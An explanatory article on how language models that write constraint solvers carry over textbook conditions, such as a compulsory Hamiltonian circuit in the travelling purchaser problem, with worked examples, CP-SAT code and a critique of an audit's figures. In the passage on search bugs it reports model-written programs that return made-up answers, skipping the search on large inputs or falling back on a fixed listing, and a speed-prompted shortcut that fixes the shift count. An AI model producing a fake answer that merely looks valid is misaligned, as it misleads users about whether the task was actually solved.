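# Template Retrieval in Large Language Models: How a Familiar Named Problem Brings In Conditions the Specification Does Not Contain

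## Named problems, specifications and imported conditions

Template retrieval occurs when a large language model uses a standard textbook formulation for a problem that looks like a textbook problem. This formulation usually fits, but sometimes it includes a condition that the problem at hand does not. For example, a model asked to plan a shopping trip in a town with several markets might treat the request as the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It might then write a program that sends the shopper to every market, even though the request did not require that.

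The clearest cases and most of the vocabulary come from combinatorial problems, where a solution is one of a finite number of arrangements, such as routes, timetables or pairings. The vocabulary also applies to ordinary programming and formal mathematics.

### Specifications, constraints and feasible sets

Suppose someone leaves a note for a flatmate: buy bread and stamps, be home by noon, walk as little as possible, and text me the shops in the order you will visit them. The note is a *specification*, the text that defines what a solution must satisfy, including its input and output format. Bread, stamps and the noon deadline are *constraints*, because an outing either meets them or fails them. Walking as little as possible is the *objective*, which only ranks the outings that meet the constraints. The *feasible set* is all candidate solutions that satisfy every constraint, here every outing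 that gets bread and stamps home by noon, however long the walk. The flatmate wants the shortest walk in that set. The note contains no condition on how many shops to visit or on passing the same shop twice, so the flatmate is free to choose.

A computer needs the note in a stricter form. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025) write a problem as four parts (X, D, C, f) in *DCP-Bench-Open*, a collection of 164 combinatorial problems for testing language models. X is the list of variables, which are the quantities to decide. D gives each variable its domain, the finite set of values it may take. C is the list of constraints, each of which allows some combinations of values and excludes the rest, and f is the objective. An assignment of values is feasible if every value lies in its domain and every constraint allows the combination. If there is no f, any feasible assignment is a solution.

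Google's *CP-SAT Solver*, the introductory page for a constraint-solving program, gives an example with three variables, x, y and z, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. The only constraint is that x and y differ, so 18 of the 27 possible assignments are feasible. Because no constraint applies to z, it may equal x or y. A modeller who assumed that all three must differ would be left with only six assignments.

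*Formalisation* means translating a natural-language problem or theorem into a language that a solver or proof checker can process. It is called *autoformalisation* when a language model does it. For a combinatorial problem, the result is a *formal model*, which is distinct from the language model that may have written it.

### Four named problems

A *named problem* is a problem with a known name and a standard textbook form. Each of the four problems below has customary conditions that experienced people hardly notice any more.

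The *travelling salesman problem* is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list exactly once and returns to the start, given the distance between each pair of cities. A closed route that visits every location exactly once is called a *Hamiltonian circuit*, so the task is to find the shortest one.

In the *travelling purchaser* problem, a purchaser must buy everything on a shopping list and return home at the lowest combined cost of travel and goods. Markets sell the goods at different prices, sometimes in limited quantities. The purchaser need not visit every market, which Manerba, Mansini and Riera-Ledesma (2016), in *The Traveling Purchaser Problem and its Variants*, single out as a crucial difference from most routing problems.

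In the *knapsack problem*, each item has a weight and a value, the bag has a weight limit, and the aim is to pack as much value as possible without exceeding the limit. The best-known version has only one copy of each item, and items cannot be divided.

*Bipartite matching* involves two groups, say workers and jobs, and a list of which workers can do which jobs. The task is to form compatible pairs, with each worker and each job in at most one pair, so that either the number of pairs or their total value is as large as possible.

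A *template* is the usual formulation of a named problem, including its variables, constraints and code. Real tasks can differ from the template. For example, a warehouse may stock forty copies of one item, and a tutor may take on several pupils at once. A specification can therefore resemble a named problem in nearly every respect and still lack one of its conditions.

The templates for the travelling salesman and the travelling purchaser differ only slightly. In the formulation that Manerba and colleagues give for the purchaser, every market h has a variable y_h, equal to 1 if the purchaser visits h and 0 if not. One constraint requires the number of trip legs arriving at h and the number leaving it to each equal y_h. If every y_h is fixed at 1, the routing part becomes the travelling salesman problem. This adds a requirement that the purchaser's problem does not contain, unless the shopping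 list already forces a visit to every market. If each market sells a needed product that no other market has, for example, the purchaser's problem is the same as the salesman's.

### What solvers and proof checkers establish

A *solver* is a program that searches for a solution to a formal model, in which the modeller has written down the conditions a solution must meet. CP-SAT, the solver in Google's small example, ends a run with one of five status values. OPTIMAL means that it found a best solution, FEASIBLE that it found a solution that may not be the best, INFEASIBLE that it proved there is no solution, and UNKNOWN that it stopped before settling the matter. MODEL_INVALID means that the model failed CP-SAT's own validation step, not that the model misrepresents the problem. The solver never receives the original text, so its status values cannot show whether the model matches the text.

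A formal model can disagree with the specification in two ways, and a single model can do both. *Over-constraint* means that the model forbids solutions the specification allows, and *under-constraint* means that it allows solutions the specification forbids.

Ordinary software testing is of limited help with either. A programmer can often test code on sample inputs with known outputs, but Michailidis and colleagues point out that a comparable test of a constraint model would require the correct model or solution in advance. Researchers who build benchmarks have such a reference, called a *verifier*, which is an independent program that checks a returned solution against the intended problem. But someone has to write the verifier, and a user with a new problem will rarely have one. Reference models also contain mistakes. When Michailidis and colleagues revised their benchmark, they had to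 correct some models that were over-constrained, for instance because of constraints added to remove mirror-image duplicates of the same solution.

Mathematics has the same gap. A proof checker such as Lean tests whether a proof of a formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The strictest procedure in the manual uses a tool that compares the submitted theorem with a trusted version, including every definition behind it, and runs the proof through several independently written checkers. According to the manual, even this procedure depends on the trusted statement having been written without error.

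The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who believe they have proved something, warns that anyone can define a complicated statement in Lean and call it TheRiemannHypothesis, and that a proof of that statement need not be a proof of the actual Riemann hypothesis. Lean's mathematical library contains versions of several famous theorems and conjectures that its maintainers have compared with the originals. For a theorem outside the library, the guidelines require that a Lean expert be able to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

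### Template retrieval and imported conditions

In *template retrieval*, a model recognises a problem as a named type and carries over that type's template, which comes from its training rather than a database search. An *imported condition* is a constraint or assumption that comes from the template and has no basis in the specification.

Template retrieval does not always import conditions, because the template may fit exactly or the language model may remove the parts that do not belong. Some extra constraints are also not imported conditions. Modellers often add constraints that already follow from the specification, because these can speed up the search without changing the feasible set. A language model can also make up a limit that appears in no textbook. Vague texts are harder to judge. An instruction to "visit the markets" could reasonably mean all of them, so a reader cannot say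 with confidence that a condition requiring a visit to every market has no basis in the text.

Template retrieval differs from *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, the text that the language model receives. Michailidis and colleagues tested a system that compares a new problem with a database of earlier problems and their finished formal models, then places the most similar ones (eight in their experiments) in the prompt before the new problem. Anyone can inspect which examples were added. Template retrieval uses no database and leaves no such record, so an engineer who suspects it usually has to infer it from the code.

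*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, May 2026) calls this idea *associative recall*. Wang and colleagues had three language models write solvers for 100 combinatorial problems, then read the code behind a large share of the wrong answers. In some of that code, they found that the model "names the problem before it reads it". Their main example is the travelling purchaser problem, for which two of the models independently imposed a Hamiltonian circuit over every city. They also mention kidney exchange, the arrangement of swaps among patients and donors, which triggers a matching template. They consider each retrieval "approximately right" and attribute the errors to the conditions that usually accompany the template. Associative recall was one of four mechanisms in the audit and accounted for a minority of the errors. Wang and colleagues did not look inside the models, so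 they inferred from the code that naming comes before reading. That inference is reasonable where a textbook condition appears without any support in the specification, but the code alone cannot show the order in which things happened.

### Why recognition usually helps, and what goes wrong

Most problems that look standard are standard. Someone who lists a depot and twenty delivery addresses and wants a short round trip very probably has a travelling salesman problem, and may have left out "visit each address once" because it seemed too obvious. In that case, the template supplies a condition that the writer expected any competent reader to assume.

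A template also settles how to define the variables. This choice is difficult because the same problem usually allows several definitions, and much of the skill in modelling lies in picking a good one. Human experts borrow formulations for this reason. Manerba and colleagues describe formulations of the travelling purchaser problem that researchers took directly from the travelling salesman problem, including one that numbers the stops in order of visit so that a route cannot split into separate loops. However, the researchers adapted these formulations to keep the choice of which markets to visit.

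The evidence that recognition helps language models is only indirect. The problems in *DCP-Bench-Open* are well known, and Michailidis and colleagues reached up to 91% accuracy on them. *CP-Agent* (2025) presents a system that runs its own code, reads the solver's feedback and revises its formal model. It solved all 101 problems in an earlier version of the same collection, after the researchers had clarified some ambiguous descriptions. Language models can therefore do very well on familiar problems, but neither experiment shows that familiarity is the reason, because neither compared a recognisable problem with an equally hard unrecognisable one. Slightly more direct evidence comes from an earlier result cited by Michailidis and colleagues, in which adding similar problems and their formal models to the prompt made the generated formal models more accurate. Having a related formulation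 therefore seems to help, at least when it comes from a database.

A misapplied template is troublesome because it seldom causes a crash. Michailidis and colleagues separate detectable errors, such as invalid code or a timeout, from modelling errors, where the code runs but yields a wrong solution or none. Repairing detectable errors can expose or create modelling errors. When they had the language model Kimi K2 check and correct its own work once, its detectable errors fell from 37 to 16 and its modelling errors rose from 17 to 31. Those figures include all modelling errors, and nobody has counted how many involved a template.

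Automatic checks during code generation often catch only detectable errors. Wang and colleagues first ran each generated program on a small case, to see whether it worked and returned output in the right format, and then on a harder case, to see whether it finished in time. They compared the answers with the verifier only later, in the evaluation. A user without a verifier can't make that comparison, and a shopping program that wrongly requires a visit to every market, as in the travelling salesman problem, can still run without errors and return a correctly formatted route with the status OPTIMAL.

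## What an imported condition does to the solutions

When a program wrongly sends a shopper to every market, how much the mistake matters depends on which other plans the program has ruled out. Wang and colleagues analyse this by comparing two feasible sets for one *instance* at a time, meaning a problem together with particular data, such as the prices and distances in one town. F_ref is the feasible set of the intended problem, which in practice means the solutions the verifier accepts. F_llm is the feasible set of the formal model that the language model wrote, and the solver searches only F_llm.

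Adding a condition to a correct model can only remove solutions, so F_llm lies inside F_ref. But a template can also lack a condition that the specification contains. If the language model doesn't add it, F_llm can include solutions outside F_ref.

### Comparing the two feasible sets

The same error can be harmless when the user will accept any solution, such as a timetable without clashes, but harmful when the user wants the best one, such as the cheapest route. The table assumes that the solver finishes its search, that F_ref is not empty, and that both models have the same objective.

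| Relation between the sets | If the user wants any solution | If the user wants the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| F_llm = F_ref | A correct solution | A best solution |
| F_llm is smaller than F_ref but not empty | A correct solution | A permitted solution, possibly not the best |
| F_llm is empty | INFEASIBLE | INFEASIBLE |
| F_llm contains solutions outside F_ref | A solution that may break a rule | A solution that may break a rule, sometimes at an impossibly low cost |

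In the second row, the solver chooses from fewer solutions, all of them permitted. If f is the cost to minimise, then

min f over F_llm ≥ min f over F_ref.

An imported condition leaves the minimum unchanged if at least one of the best solutions to the problem as specified also meets that condition. If none does, the user gets a valid plan that is worse than necessary. Wang and colleagues call such a plan *suboptimal*.

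In the last row, the outcome depends on which solution the solver returns. If the formal model only omits a rule, F_llm contains all of F_ref plus some forbidden solutions. When the best solution in F_llm obeys the missing rule, it is also the true optimum, because no solution in the larger set is better. Otherwise the solver may return a forbidden solution. If the model also adds a false rule, even a permitted solution may be suboptimal.

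Wang and colleagues label a returned solution *UNSAT* when it contradicts the verifier's constraints. This label is easy to confuse with the solver's status INFEASIBLE, which means the user receives no solution. An UNSAT solution does reach the user, and it looks fine but is wrong.

### A shopping trip at twice the price

Suppose a purchaser lives at D and can shop at markets A, B and C. The distances are 2 between D and A, 3 between D and B, and 2 between A and B. Market C is 10 from each of the others and from D. Good 1 costs 5 at A and 4 at C, and good 2 costs 4 at B, its only seller. The purchaser needs one of each and wants the lowest total cost of travel and purchases, where each unit of distance costs 1.

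Every plan must include B, and either A or C for good 1. These are the best plans for each possible choice of markets:

| Markets visited | Route | Travel | Purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | D–A–B–D | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| B and C | D–B–C–D | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| A, B and C | D–A–B–C–D | 24 | 8 | 32 |

The correct answer is 16. If the program imports the travelling salesman's requirement to visit every location, only the last row remains and the answer is 32. The detour through C adds 17 to the travel and saves 1 on good 1. The plan breaks no stated rule, and the solver correctly reports it as optimal for the model it received.

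If no route visits a market twice, and we count each direction of travel and each choice of where to buy good 1 separately, there are 16 plans. Twelve of them visit every market, so the imported condition removes only four, but those are the four cheapest. The share of F_ref that survives is therefore a poor measure of the damage.

Small changes to the example can also leave the program with no solution. Suppose the purchaser asks for any trip that costs at most 20. The trip through A and B qualifies, but no trip through all three markets does, so the program reports INFEASIBLE. It also reports INFEASIBLE without a budget if the only road to C runs from B, because a circuit that includes C would have to pass through B twice. The trip that costs 16 is still possible in that case, since it skips C.

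### How one line of code adds the condition

In CP-SAT, this requirement can enter through a single line. Wang and colleagues quote it from the program that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for the travelling purchaser problem:

```
model.AddCircuit(arcs)
```

Here `arcs` is a list of possible legs of the journey. Each entry gives a starting point, a destination and a variable that is true if the route uses that leg. Google's *cp model*, the reference page for CP-SAT's Python interface, describes the method under its newer spelling, `add_circuit`. The constraint fails unless every location that is not on the route has a loop, an arc from the location to itself, whose variable is true. According to Google's documentation of the underlying C++ code, the circuit must go through every location if the list contains no loops.

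This follows from how the constraint counts arcs. For OR-Tools 9.15, the version Wang and colleagues used, Google specifies that every location with any arcs must have exactly one selected arc in and one out. The selected arcs that are not loops must form a single circuit. A loop at C counts as both the arc in and the arc out, so C can meet the rule without a visit from the purchaser. Without a loop, the purchaser must travel into and out of C, at a cost of 10 for each leg.

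`AddCircuit` therefore suits both the travelling purchaser problem and the travelling salesman problem. The difference is in the list that the program passes to it, so a reviewer who reads only the `AddCircuit` line can't tell whether the program forces a visit to every market. Language models can write the version with loops. One program in the same study used it for a chess puzzle in which a knight's closed tour covers only some of the squares, with a loop for each square the tour could skip.

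The repair for the purchaser takes a few more lines. In the code below, `markets` leaves out the home D, which needs no loop because every trip starts and ends there. The variable `buy[g, h]` is true if the purchaser buys good g at market h.

```
for h in markets:
    skip[h] = model.NewBoolVar(f"skip_{h}")
    arcs.append((h, h, skip[h]))

model.AddCircuit(arcs)

for h in markets:
    for g in sold_at[h]:
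        model.AddImplication(buy[g, h], skip[h].Not())
```

The first loop of the program gives each market an optional arc to itself. The last loop ensures that the purchaser buys only at markets on the route. The solver can then select D–A, A–B, B–D and the arc from C to itself, and it finds the plan that costs 16.

The last loop is easy to forget because the travelling salesman problem involves no purchases, so its template has no equivalent. Leaving the loop out under-constrains the model. The solver could then send the purchaser from D to A and back for 4, and still buy good 1 at C and good 2 at B for another 8. The total of 12 is lower than any real plan can achieve, because the purchaser never visits B or C.

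As long as the program forces a visit to every market, this omission makes no difference, because the purchaser passes every seller anyway. The original program could therefore contain both mistakes and still return a valid plan costing 32. An engineer who added only the loops would get an impossible plan instead of an expensive but valid one, and might conclude that the loops were the problem.

Activimetrics links the same two kinds of variable in a worked example that assigns shifts to drivers. A loop there is true exactly when a driver skips a shift, so a driver performs every shift on the route and no others. That is right for shifts, but it would be too strict for shopping, where a purchaser may pass through a market without buying anything. If the road through A were shorter than the direct road to B, this link could rule out the cheapest trip. The repair above avoids this because it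 only requires the purchaser to visit each market where they buy something.

In MiniZinc, a modelling language that Wang and colleagues also tested, the condition can enter through the choice of constraint. The `circuit` constraint requires a route to visit every location, while `subcircuit` allows it to leave some out. An ordinary Python program has the same flaw if it tries only orderings of the full list of markets.

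Wang and colleagues logged the audited travelling purchaser failures as UNSAT, which fits poorly with this analysis. A program whose only fault is requiring a visit to every market should return a permitted plan that costs too much, and so be labelled suboptimal, unless no such circuit exists and the program returns nothing. They attribute some of these failures to a poor link between purchases and visits, which could explain the label wherever the program lets the route skip markets. The other failures probably involved a further fault, perhaps in how the program reported its answer. The compulsory circuit in the code is good evidence of an imported condition, but it doesn't by itself explain why the verifier rejected the solution.

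### Two tasks and a one-to-one rule

A matching template can do the same damage in a problem without routes. Suppose two workers are available for two tasks. One charges 1 per task, the other charges 9, and the specification lets one worker do both tasks. The cheapest arrangement gives both to the first worker, for a total of 2.

In the textbook version, described in Google's OR-Tools tutorial *Solving an Assignment Problem*, each task goes to exactly one worker and each worker gets at most one task. The intended problem doesn't include the second condition, so each of the two tasks can go to either worker. This gives four possible assignments, which cost 2, 10, 10 and 18. The imported condition allows only the two that cost 10, which is five times the minimum.

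In CP-SAT, the first condition could be an `add_exactly_one` constraint for each task and the second an `add_at_most_one` constraint for each worker. Deleting the worker constraints fixes the problem, and nothing has to replace them.

If only the cheap worker is available, the correct answer is still 2, but the template has no solution because one task has nobody to do it. The same happens whenever there are more tasks than workers. *Package ortools*, the documentation for using CP-SAT from the programming language OCaml, explains the status Infeasible as "the constraints are too restrictive". That is true here, but the user may not know that the language model added one of those constraints. A manager who trusts the result might hire a second worker or cancel a task for no reason.

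If the result is INFEASIBLE, someone who did both tasks alone last week has good reason to suspect the formal model, because they know that an arrangement exists. They would have no such reason if the result were a total of 10.

### Why the condition may go unnoticed

An imported condition is sometimes harmless, as when the shopping list already requires a visit to every market and F_llm equals F_ref. In problems that ask for any solution, it is also harmless as long as some solution remains. A modeller who wrongly made all three variables differ in Google's small example would still get a correct answer, unless the user wanted to count or list all the feasible assignments.

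An imported condition can also remove solutions without removing the best one. In the shopping example, suppose A cuts its price for good 1 to 2, and the purchaser also needs a third good, which costs 40 at A and 1 at C. The best trip that skips C costs 53, the best trip that skips A costs 32, and a trip to all three markets costs 31. A correct program and a faulty one that requires a visit to every market would both return 31. If A then lowers the price of the third good to 10, the trip that skips C costs 23, but the faulty program still returns 31. A correct answer on one instance therefore does not show that the condition belongs in the program. A test in which every product has a single seller would be especially uninformative.

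When the condition does harm, checking the returned plan against the specification won't reveal it. The plan for 32 starts and ends at D, includes both goods, and has a correct total. It passes every check because it belongs to F_ref. Its only odd detail, that the purchaser passes through A without buying anything, looks natural because A is on the way to B. By contrast, the plan for 12 fails as soon as someone notices that the purchaser never went to B or C.

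To expose an over-constraint, someone needs a solution that the formal model forbids, such as a cheaper plan from past experience or the result of running the solver again without the suspected condition. In a town with three markets, anyone can find the cheaper trip by hand, but with fifty markets a person is unlikely to try. Extra hypotheses cause a similar difficulty in formal mathematics, because a proof that uses them can be valid and still cover fewer cases than the original theorem.

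The feasible sets also leave out the objective, so a reviewer who compared only the constraints would miss an error in it. A program could allow exactly the right plans and still rank them by distance alone, as the travelling salesman template does. In the original shopping example this makes no difference, because the shortest trip that gets both goods is also the cheapest. But if A charged 50 for good 1, the same trip would cost 61, while the longer trip through B and C would still cost 31.

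## What an audit of model-written solvers found

The compulsory circuit in the travelling purchaser programs shows that a language model can import a condition that the specification does not contain, but not how often this happens. In the most direct count, Wang and colleagues attributed 16% of the wrong answers in their audit to associative recall. That figure is based on four programs, and the sample may leave out many of the purest cases.

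### Three ways of writing a solver

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 100 combinatorial problems, called CP-SynC-XL. For 58 of them the program can return any valid solution, and for the other 42 it must find the best one. Song and Cohen (2026) assembled the problems, mainly from public collections, for an earlier benchmark in *CP-SynC* that had one instance per problem. Wang and colleagues collected or generated more instances, bringing the total to 4,577, with a median of 60 per problem. They dropped every instance that their reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds, so the published results cover only 2,565.

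Three language models took part: GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each wrote a solver for every problem in three ways:

- **Plain Python:** the model could use only the standard library and had to write the search itself.
- **Python + OR-Tools:** the model described the variables and constraints through CP-SAT's Python interface, and CP-SAT did the searching.
- **MiniZinc + OR-Tools:** the model wrote the description in MiniZinc, plus a short Python function to put the result into the required format. CP-SAT again did the searching.

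The researchers also varied the prompt. The baseline prompt asked only for a correct solver, and a second prompt also asked for speed. The audit of mistranslations covers the baseline. In each setting, a model wrote one program per problem, with up to four rounds of repair, and that program had to handle every instance.

The results for the baseline prompt were as follows:

| Way of writing the solver | Measure | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
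|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | Correct rate | 29.1% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| | Fidelity | 60.9% | 81.2% | 85.6% |
| Python + OR-Tools | Correct rate | 43.9% | 70.2% | 71.6% |
| | Fidelity | 83.9% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
| MiniZinc + OR-Tools | Correct rate | 30.0% | 52.2% | 54.4% |
| | Fidelity | 88.8% | 92.4% | 92.5% |

The *correct rate* is the share of all instances for which the program returned a solution the verifier accepted. *Fidelity* is the share of returned solutions that the verifier accepted, so it excludes instances on which the program ran out of time. GPT-5.3-Codex's OR-Tools programs returned a solution for 78.6% of instances and a correct one for 70.2%, which gives a fidelity of 89.3%.

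Python + OR-Tools had the highest correct rate for every language model, and MiniZinc had the highest fidelity. MiniZinc's high fidelity makes sense because a MiniZinc program has to pass type checks before it runs, and CP-SAT returns only assignments that satisfy the formal model. A plain Python program can return anything. But neither safeguard helps when the formal model is wrong, and between 7.5% and 11.2% of the solutions from MiniZinc programs were still wrong.

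### How an answer earns the verdict UNSAT

In the baseline Python + OR-Tools setting, the three models' programs returned 939 wrong answers. Wang and colleagues labelled 837 of them UNSAT, meaning the returned solution contradicts the verifier's constraints. Another 87 were suboptimal, and the remaining 15 were labelled invalid, a catch-all category. Timeouts were more common than wrong answers of any kind.

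In the original benchmark, according to Song and Cohen, a short script converts each answer into values for the variables of a reference model. The verifier adds those values to the model as equations and uses a solver to check whether the model still has a solution. If it has none, the answer fails. For optimisation problems, the objective value that the program reported must also match the one that the reference model computes. If it does, the verifier then checks whether a better solution exists.

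A valid shopping trip with a wrong total would therefore fail before the verifier checked for a cheaper one. If Wang and colleagues kept this procedure, as their description suggests, it may explain some of the travelling purchaser failures that seem like they should have been classed as suboptimal.

They also use the label loosely at least once. A program for scheduling bus drivers built a formal model with no solutions, and they report the verdict as UNSAT, although by their own definitions it belongs under "no solution". Some of the 837 cases could be of this kind.

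The verifier deserves some trust because Song and Cohen removed constraints from the reference models that the problem text did not imply, and they checked the language model's conversion scripts by hand. Their verdicts also agreed almost perfectly with human-written tests, but that comparison covered only the problems shared with an older benchmark, numbered 1 to 30. If CP-SynC-XL keeps the same numbering, ten of the twelve audited problems fall outside the comparison.

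### Five mechanisms

Wang and colleagues read the programs for the twelve problems with the most UNSAT verdicts, 750 of the 837 by their count. They concluded that all these failures arose when the language model translated the text into a formal model. They sorted the failures into four mechanisms and added a fifth for plain Python.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
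| M1, associative recall | The program follows a template, including conditions the problem lacks | A travelling purchaser route through every city | 120 (16%) |
| M2, dropped constraints | The program omits one or more stated constraints | The Rehearsal problem, whose description runs over several paragraphs | 282 (38%) |
| M3, output-format ambiguity | The program reports its answer in a convention the verifier rejects | A kidney exchange participant without a swap, listed as their own successor | 270 (36%) |
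| M4, misread marker values | The program misreads a special number in the input | A fuel cost of zero, read as "no connection" instead of "free move" | 78 (10%) |
| M5, search bugs | The program's own search procedure is faulty | A made-up answer when the search takes too long | Plain Python only |

The compulsory circuit is the main example of associative recall, but Wang and colleagues mention two other habits that come with routing templates: giving every location a single successor and numbering the stops in order of visit.

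Dropped constraints are the largest group. The problem descriptions contain between four and ten constraints, some in the running text and others in the notes on input and output. A program that encodes seven of nine still gives CP-SAT a solvable model, and CP-SAT reports the result as OPTIMAL.

Some of these omissions could also come from a template. One of the problems in this group is a travelling salesman problem with time windows, which requires the salesman to reach each city within a set period. The plain travelling salesman template has no time windows, so a model that retrieved it would have to add them. Wang and colleagues don't report which constraints DeepSeek's program left out, so template retrieval is only a possible explanation for those 28 cases.

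Output-format ambiguity is a different sort of failure, because the program may still model the problem correctly. In kidney exchange, all three language models marked an unmatched participant by making that participant their own successor, which the reference model rejects. CP-SAT marks a location that a route skips in the same way, so the language models may have copied the convention from its interface, but nobody has tested this. The problem text rarely settles such details. For a route, it may not specify whether to list the starting point once or twice.

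In a problem called Mario, a character has to plan a route on limited fuel. GPT-5.3-Codex's program treated a zero in the fuel table as a missing connection, when it meant that the move used no fuel. A zero does mean a missing connection in many textbook graph problems, so this too looks like an assumption from a template, though the input description may have allowed either reading.

M5 has little to do with templates. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a plain Python program for tiling a large square with smaller ones, but on larger inputs it skipped the search and placed every small square in the same corner. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a program for a chess puzzle that fell back on listing squares row by row, with a comment about hoping for the best. Wang and colleagues estimate that search bugs account for about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's wrong answers in plain Python, 51% of DeepSeek's and 29% of Gemini's. They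 assumed that the search was faulty whenever a problem failed in plain Python but not in OR-Tools.

### The same problems fail for different models

Five of the twelve problems failed for all three models: travelling purchaser, kidney exchange, Coin Grid, Rehearsal and Rack Configuration. Together they account for 451 of the 736 cases that Wang and colleagues list by problem. (They single out four of the five and credit each with at least 100 wrong answers, but their own counts for Coin Grid and Rack Configuration are 75 and 44.)

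Programs for most of these problems also failed in plain Python. The travelling purchaser programs gave wrong answers on 60 instances for DeepSeek, 60 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 54 for Gemini, more than with OR-Tools. The kidney exchange programs failed at almost the same rate in Python and OR-Tools. Wang and colleagues argue that the same mechanisms apply to MiniZinc but give no counts by problem.

The audit treats the shared failures as strong evidence that the cause lies in the problem statement, such as a long list of constraints or a name that triggers a template, rather than in one model. This fits template retrieval, since models that learned from similar textbooks and code would know similar templates. However, a verifier with an unusual output convention would also make every model fail for the same reason. Kidney exchange looks like such a case. The travelling purchaser problem is better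 evidence for template retrieval, because two models independently wrote the same unnecessary requirement into their code.

### Why the repair loop gets no signal

During the repair rounds, the language model received reports of crashes, badly formatted output and timeouts. A program that drops a constraint triggers none of these. Wang and colleagues make this argument about dropped constraints, and it also applies to imported ones as long as the formal model still has a solution on the test instances.

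In the baseline Python + OR-Tools setting, the correct rate across the three models rose from 43.5% for the first working version to 47.1% for the final one. Nearly all of the gain came from instances where the first version had crashed or returned badly formatted output.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Optimization Modeling through Expert-Guided Large Language Model Reasoning*, saw a similar limit in a system for business optimisation problems. Its repair step got the code to run for 25 of 31 problems with execution errors, but only 11 of those 25 then had the right answer. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), existing optimisation modelling methods debug code only when it raises an execution error.

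An imported condition does produce a signal when it leaves the test instance with no solution, but the repair may still fail to remove it. In Song and Cohen's system, the repair prompt for an infeasible model tells the language model not to omit required constraints on the assumption that the model is too restrictive. This is sensible, since deleting constraints is an easy way to make any model solvable. But if the language model has imported the condition that a route must visit every city, it will treat that condition as required and look for the fault elsewhere.

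Song and Cohen also compared repeatedly repairing one attempt with discarding failed attempts and starting again. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, repair stopped helping at about 52% accuracy, while starting again reached about 66% with the same number of model calls. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-Next. Song and Cohen suggest that a model tends to repeat its early mistakes when repairing an attempt. A wrong template would be one such mistake, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from any other.

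### How far the 16% can be trusted

The 120 cases of associative recall come from only two problems. The travelling purchaser problem accounts for 76 of them, because Wang and colleagues divided its 152 failures equally between associative recall and dropped constraints. The exactly even split looks like a convention rather than a count of individual cases. The other 44 come from CalvinPuzzle, which only DeepSeek-V3.2 failed. Wang and colleagues do not describe the template involved or show the code.

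Each model wrote one program per problem, so the 736 cases in the breakdown come from only 24 programs. Associative recall accounts for four of them, three for the travelling purchaser and one for the puzzle. If each travelling purchaser program counts as half, the share is 2.5 out of 24, or about 10%. Four programs are enough to show that the mechanism exists, but the percentage could change a good deal if the models wrote their programs again.

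Wang and colleagues report the compulsory circuit in the programs written by GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, which failed on 37 and 55 travelling purchaser instances respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro's program failed on 60, but they don't describe its code, so it may contain the same circuit or have failed for another reason.

The counts also depend on how failures were classified. Wang and colleagues' text gives kidney exchange and Mario as examples of problems that trigger a template, but their counts assign all 108 kidney exchange failures to output format and all 51 Mario failures to misread marker values. They chose one dominant mechanism for each problem except the travelling purchaser, so a program with two faults is usually counted under only one.

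The table shows how the share of associative recall changes under other reasonable choices, and under one that is deliberately generous.

| Way of counting | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 120 of 750 | 16% |
| CalvinPuzzle has another cause | 76 of 750 | 10% |
| Gemini's travelling purchaser failures have another cause | 90 of 750 | 12% |
| All travelling purchaser failures count | 196 of 750 | 26% |
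| Kidney exchange and Mario count as well | 355 of 750 | 47% |
| Output-format failures excluded from the total | 120 of 480 | 25% |
| Share of all wrong answers in this setting | 120 of 939 | 13% |

The 47% figure is surely too high as an estimate of how often a model misunderstands a problem, because the kidney exchange programs apparently failed over a reporting convention. The 25% figure is better, since answers that the verifier rejected over their format should not count as misunderstandings.

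The published numbers contain two discrepancies. The twelve problems add up to 736 cases, not 750, but the missing 14 all fall under dropped constraints and output format, so they don't affect the count of associative recall cases. The discrepancy in DeepSeek's totals is more troubling. Its correct rate and fidelity imply about 215 wrong answers in this setting, while the audit lists 469. The corresponding figures for the other two models agree. DeepSeek supplies about 60% of the associative recall cases, so an error in its totals could shift the published share.

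The choice of sample is probably the most serious limitation. Wang and colleagues audited only UNSAT verdicts, but a program whose only fault is an imported condition should rarely return UNSAT. Such programs should appear instead among the 87 suboptimal answers, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly strict formal models but did not classify by mechanism. The audit also misses harmless imported conditions in the 58 problems that accept any solution, because an over-constrained program that finds one counts as correct.

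The published 16% is therefore best read as a rough figure for one kind of failure in models from late 2025. Imported conditions could be more common than that in these programs, because the audit could not count those that did no visible damage.

### Extra constraints that do not come from a template

Even a full audit of over-constrained programs would overstate template retrieval if it counted every extra constraint, because models added many of them in response to the prompt that asked for speed. In the bus driver problem, the aim is to use as few shifts as possible, and the input includes a lower bound on that number. GPT-5.3-Codex's faster version fixed the number of shifts at the lower bound and tried no other number. Its correct rate on that problem fell from 75% to 8.3% because the bound was usually too low to achieve. Wang and colleagues call this pattern of unsafe shortcuts the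 *heuristic trap*.

Symmetry breaking is closer to template retrieval. This common practice forbids duplicate solutions that differ only by swapping equivalent parts, such as two identical lorries, so that the solver doesn't examine the same plan twice. It is safe only if the parts are interchangeable. When the MiniZinc programs used one standard constraint of this type, the correct rate fell noticeably on 33% to 46% of the problems concerned, depending on the model. The models seem to have followed a standard modelling practice without checking that it applied, although no single named problem need have triggered it.

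### Added and missing elements in other studies

Other researchers have classified errors in model-written optimisation programs, though not by whether a template caused them. Yang and colleagues come closest, because they counted missing and added elements separately. They examined the failures of a system that ran on GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on four collections of problems. The model got 136 elements wrong, left out 56, and added 15 *spurious* ones. Spurious elements were about 7% of these errors, and missing ones were almost four times as common. In a later version of the work, incorrect elements were also the most common error for two other prompting methods.

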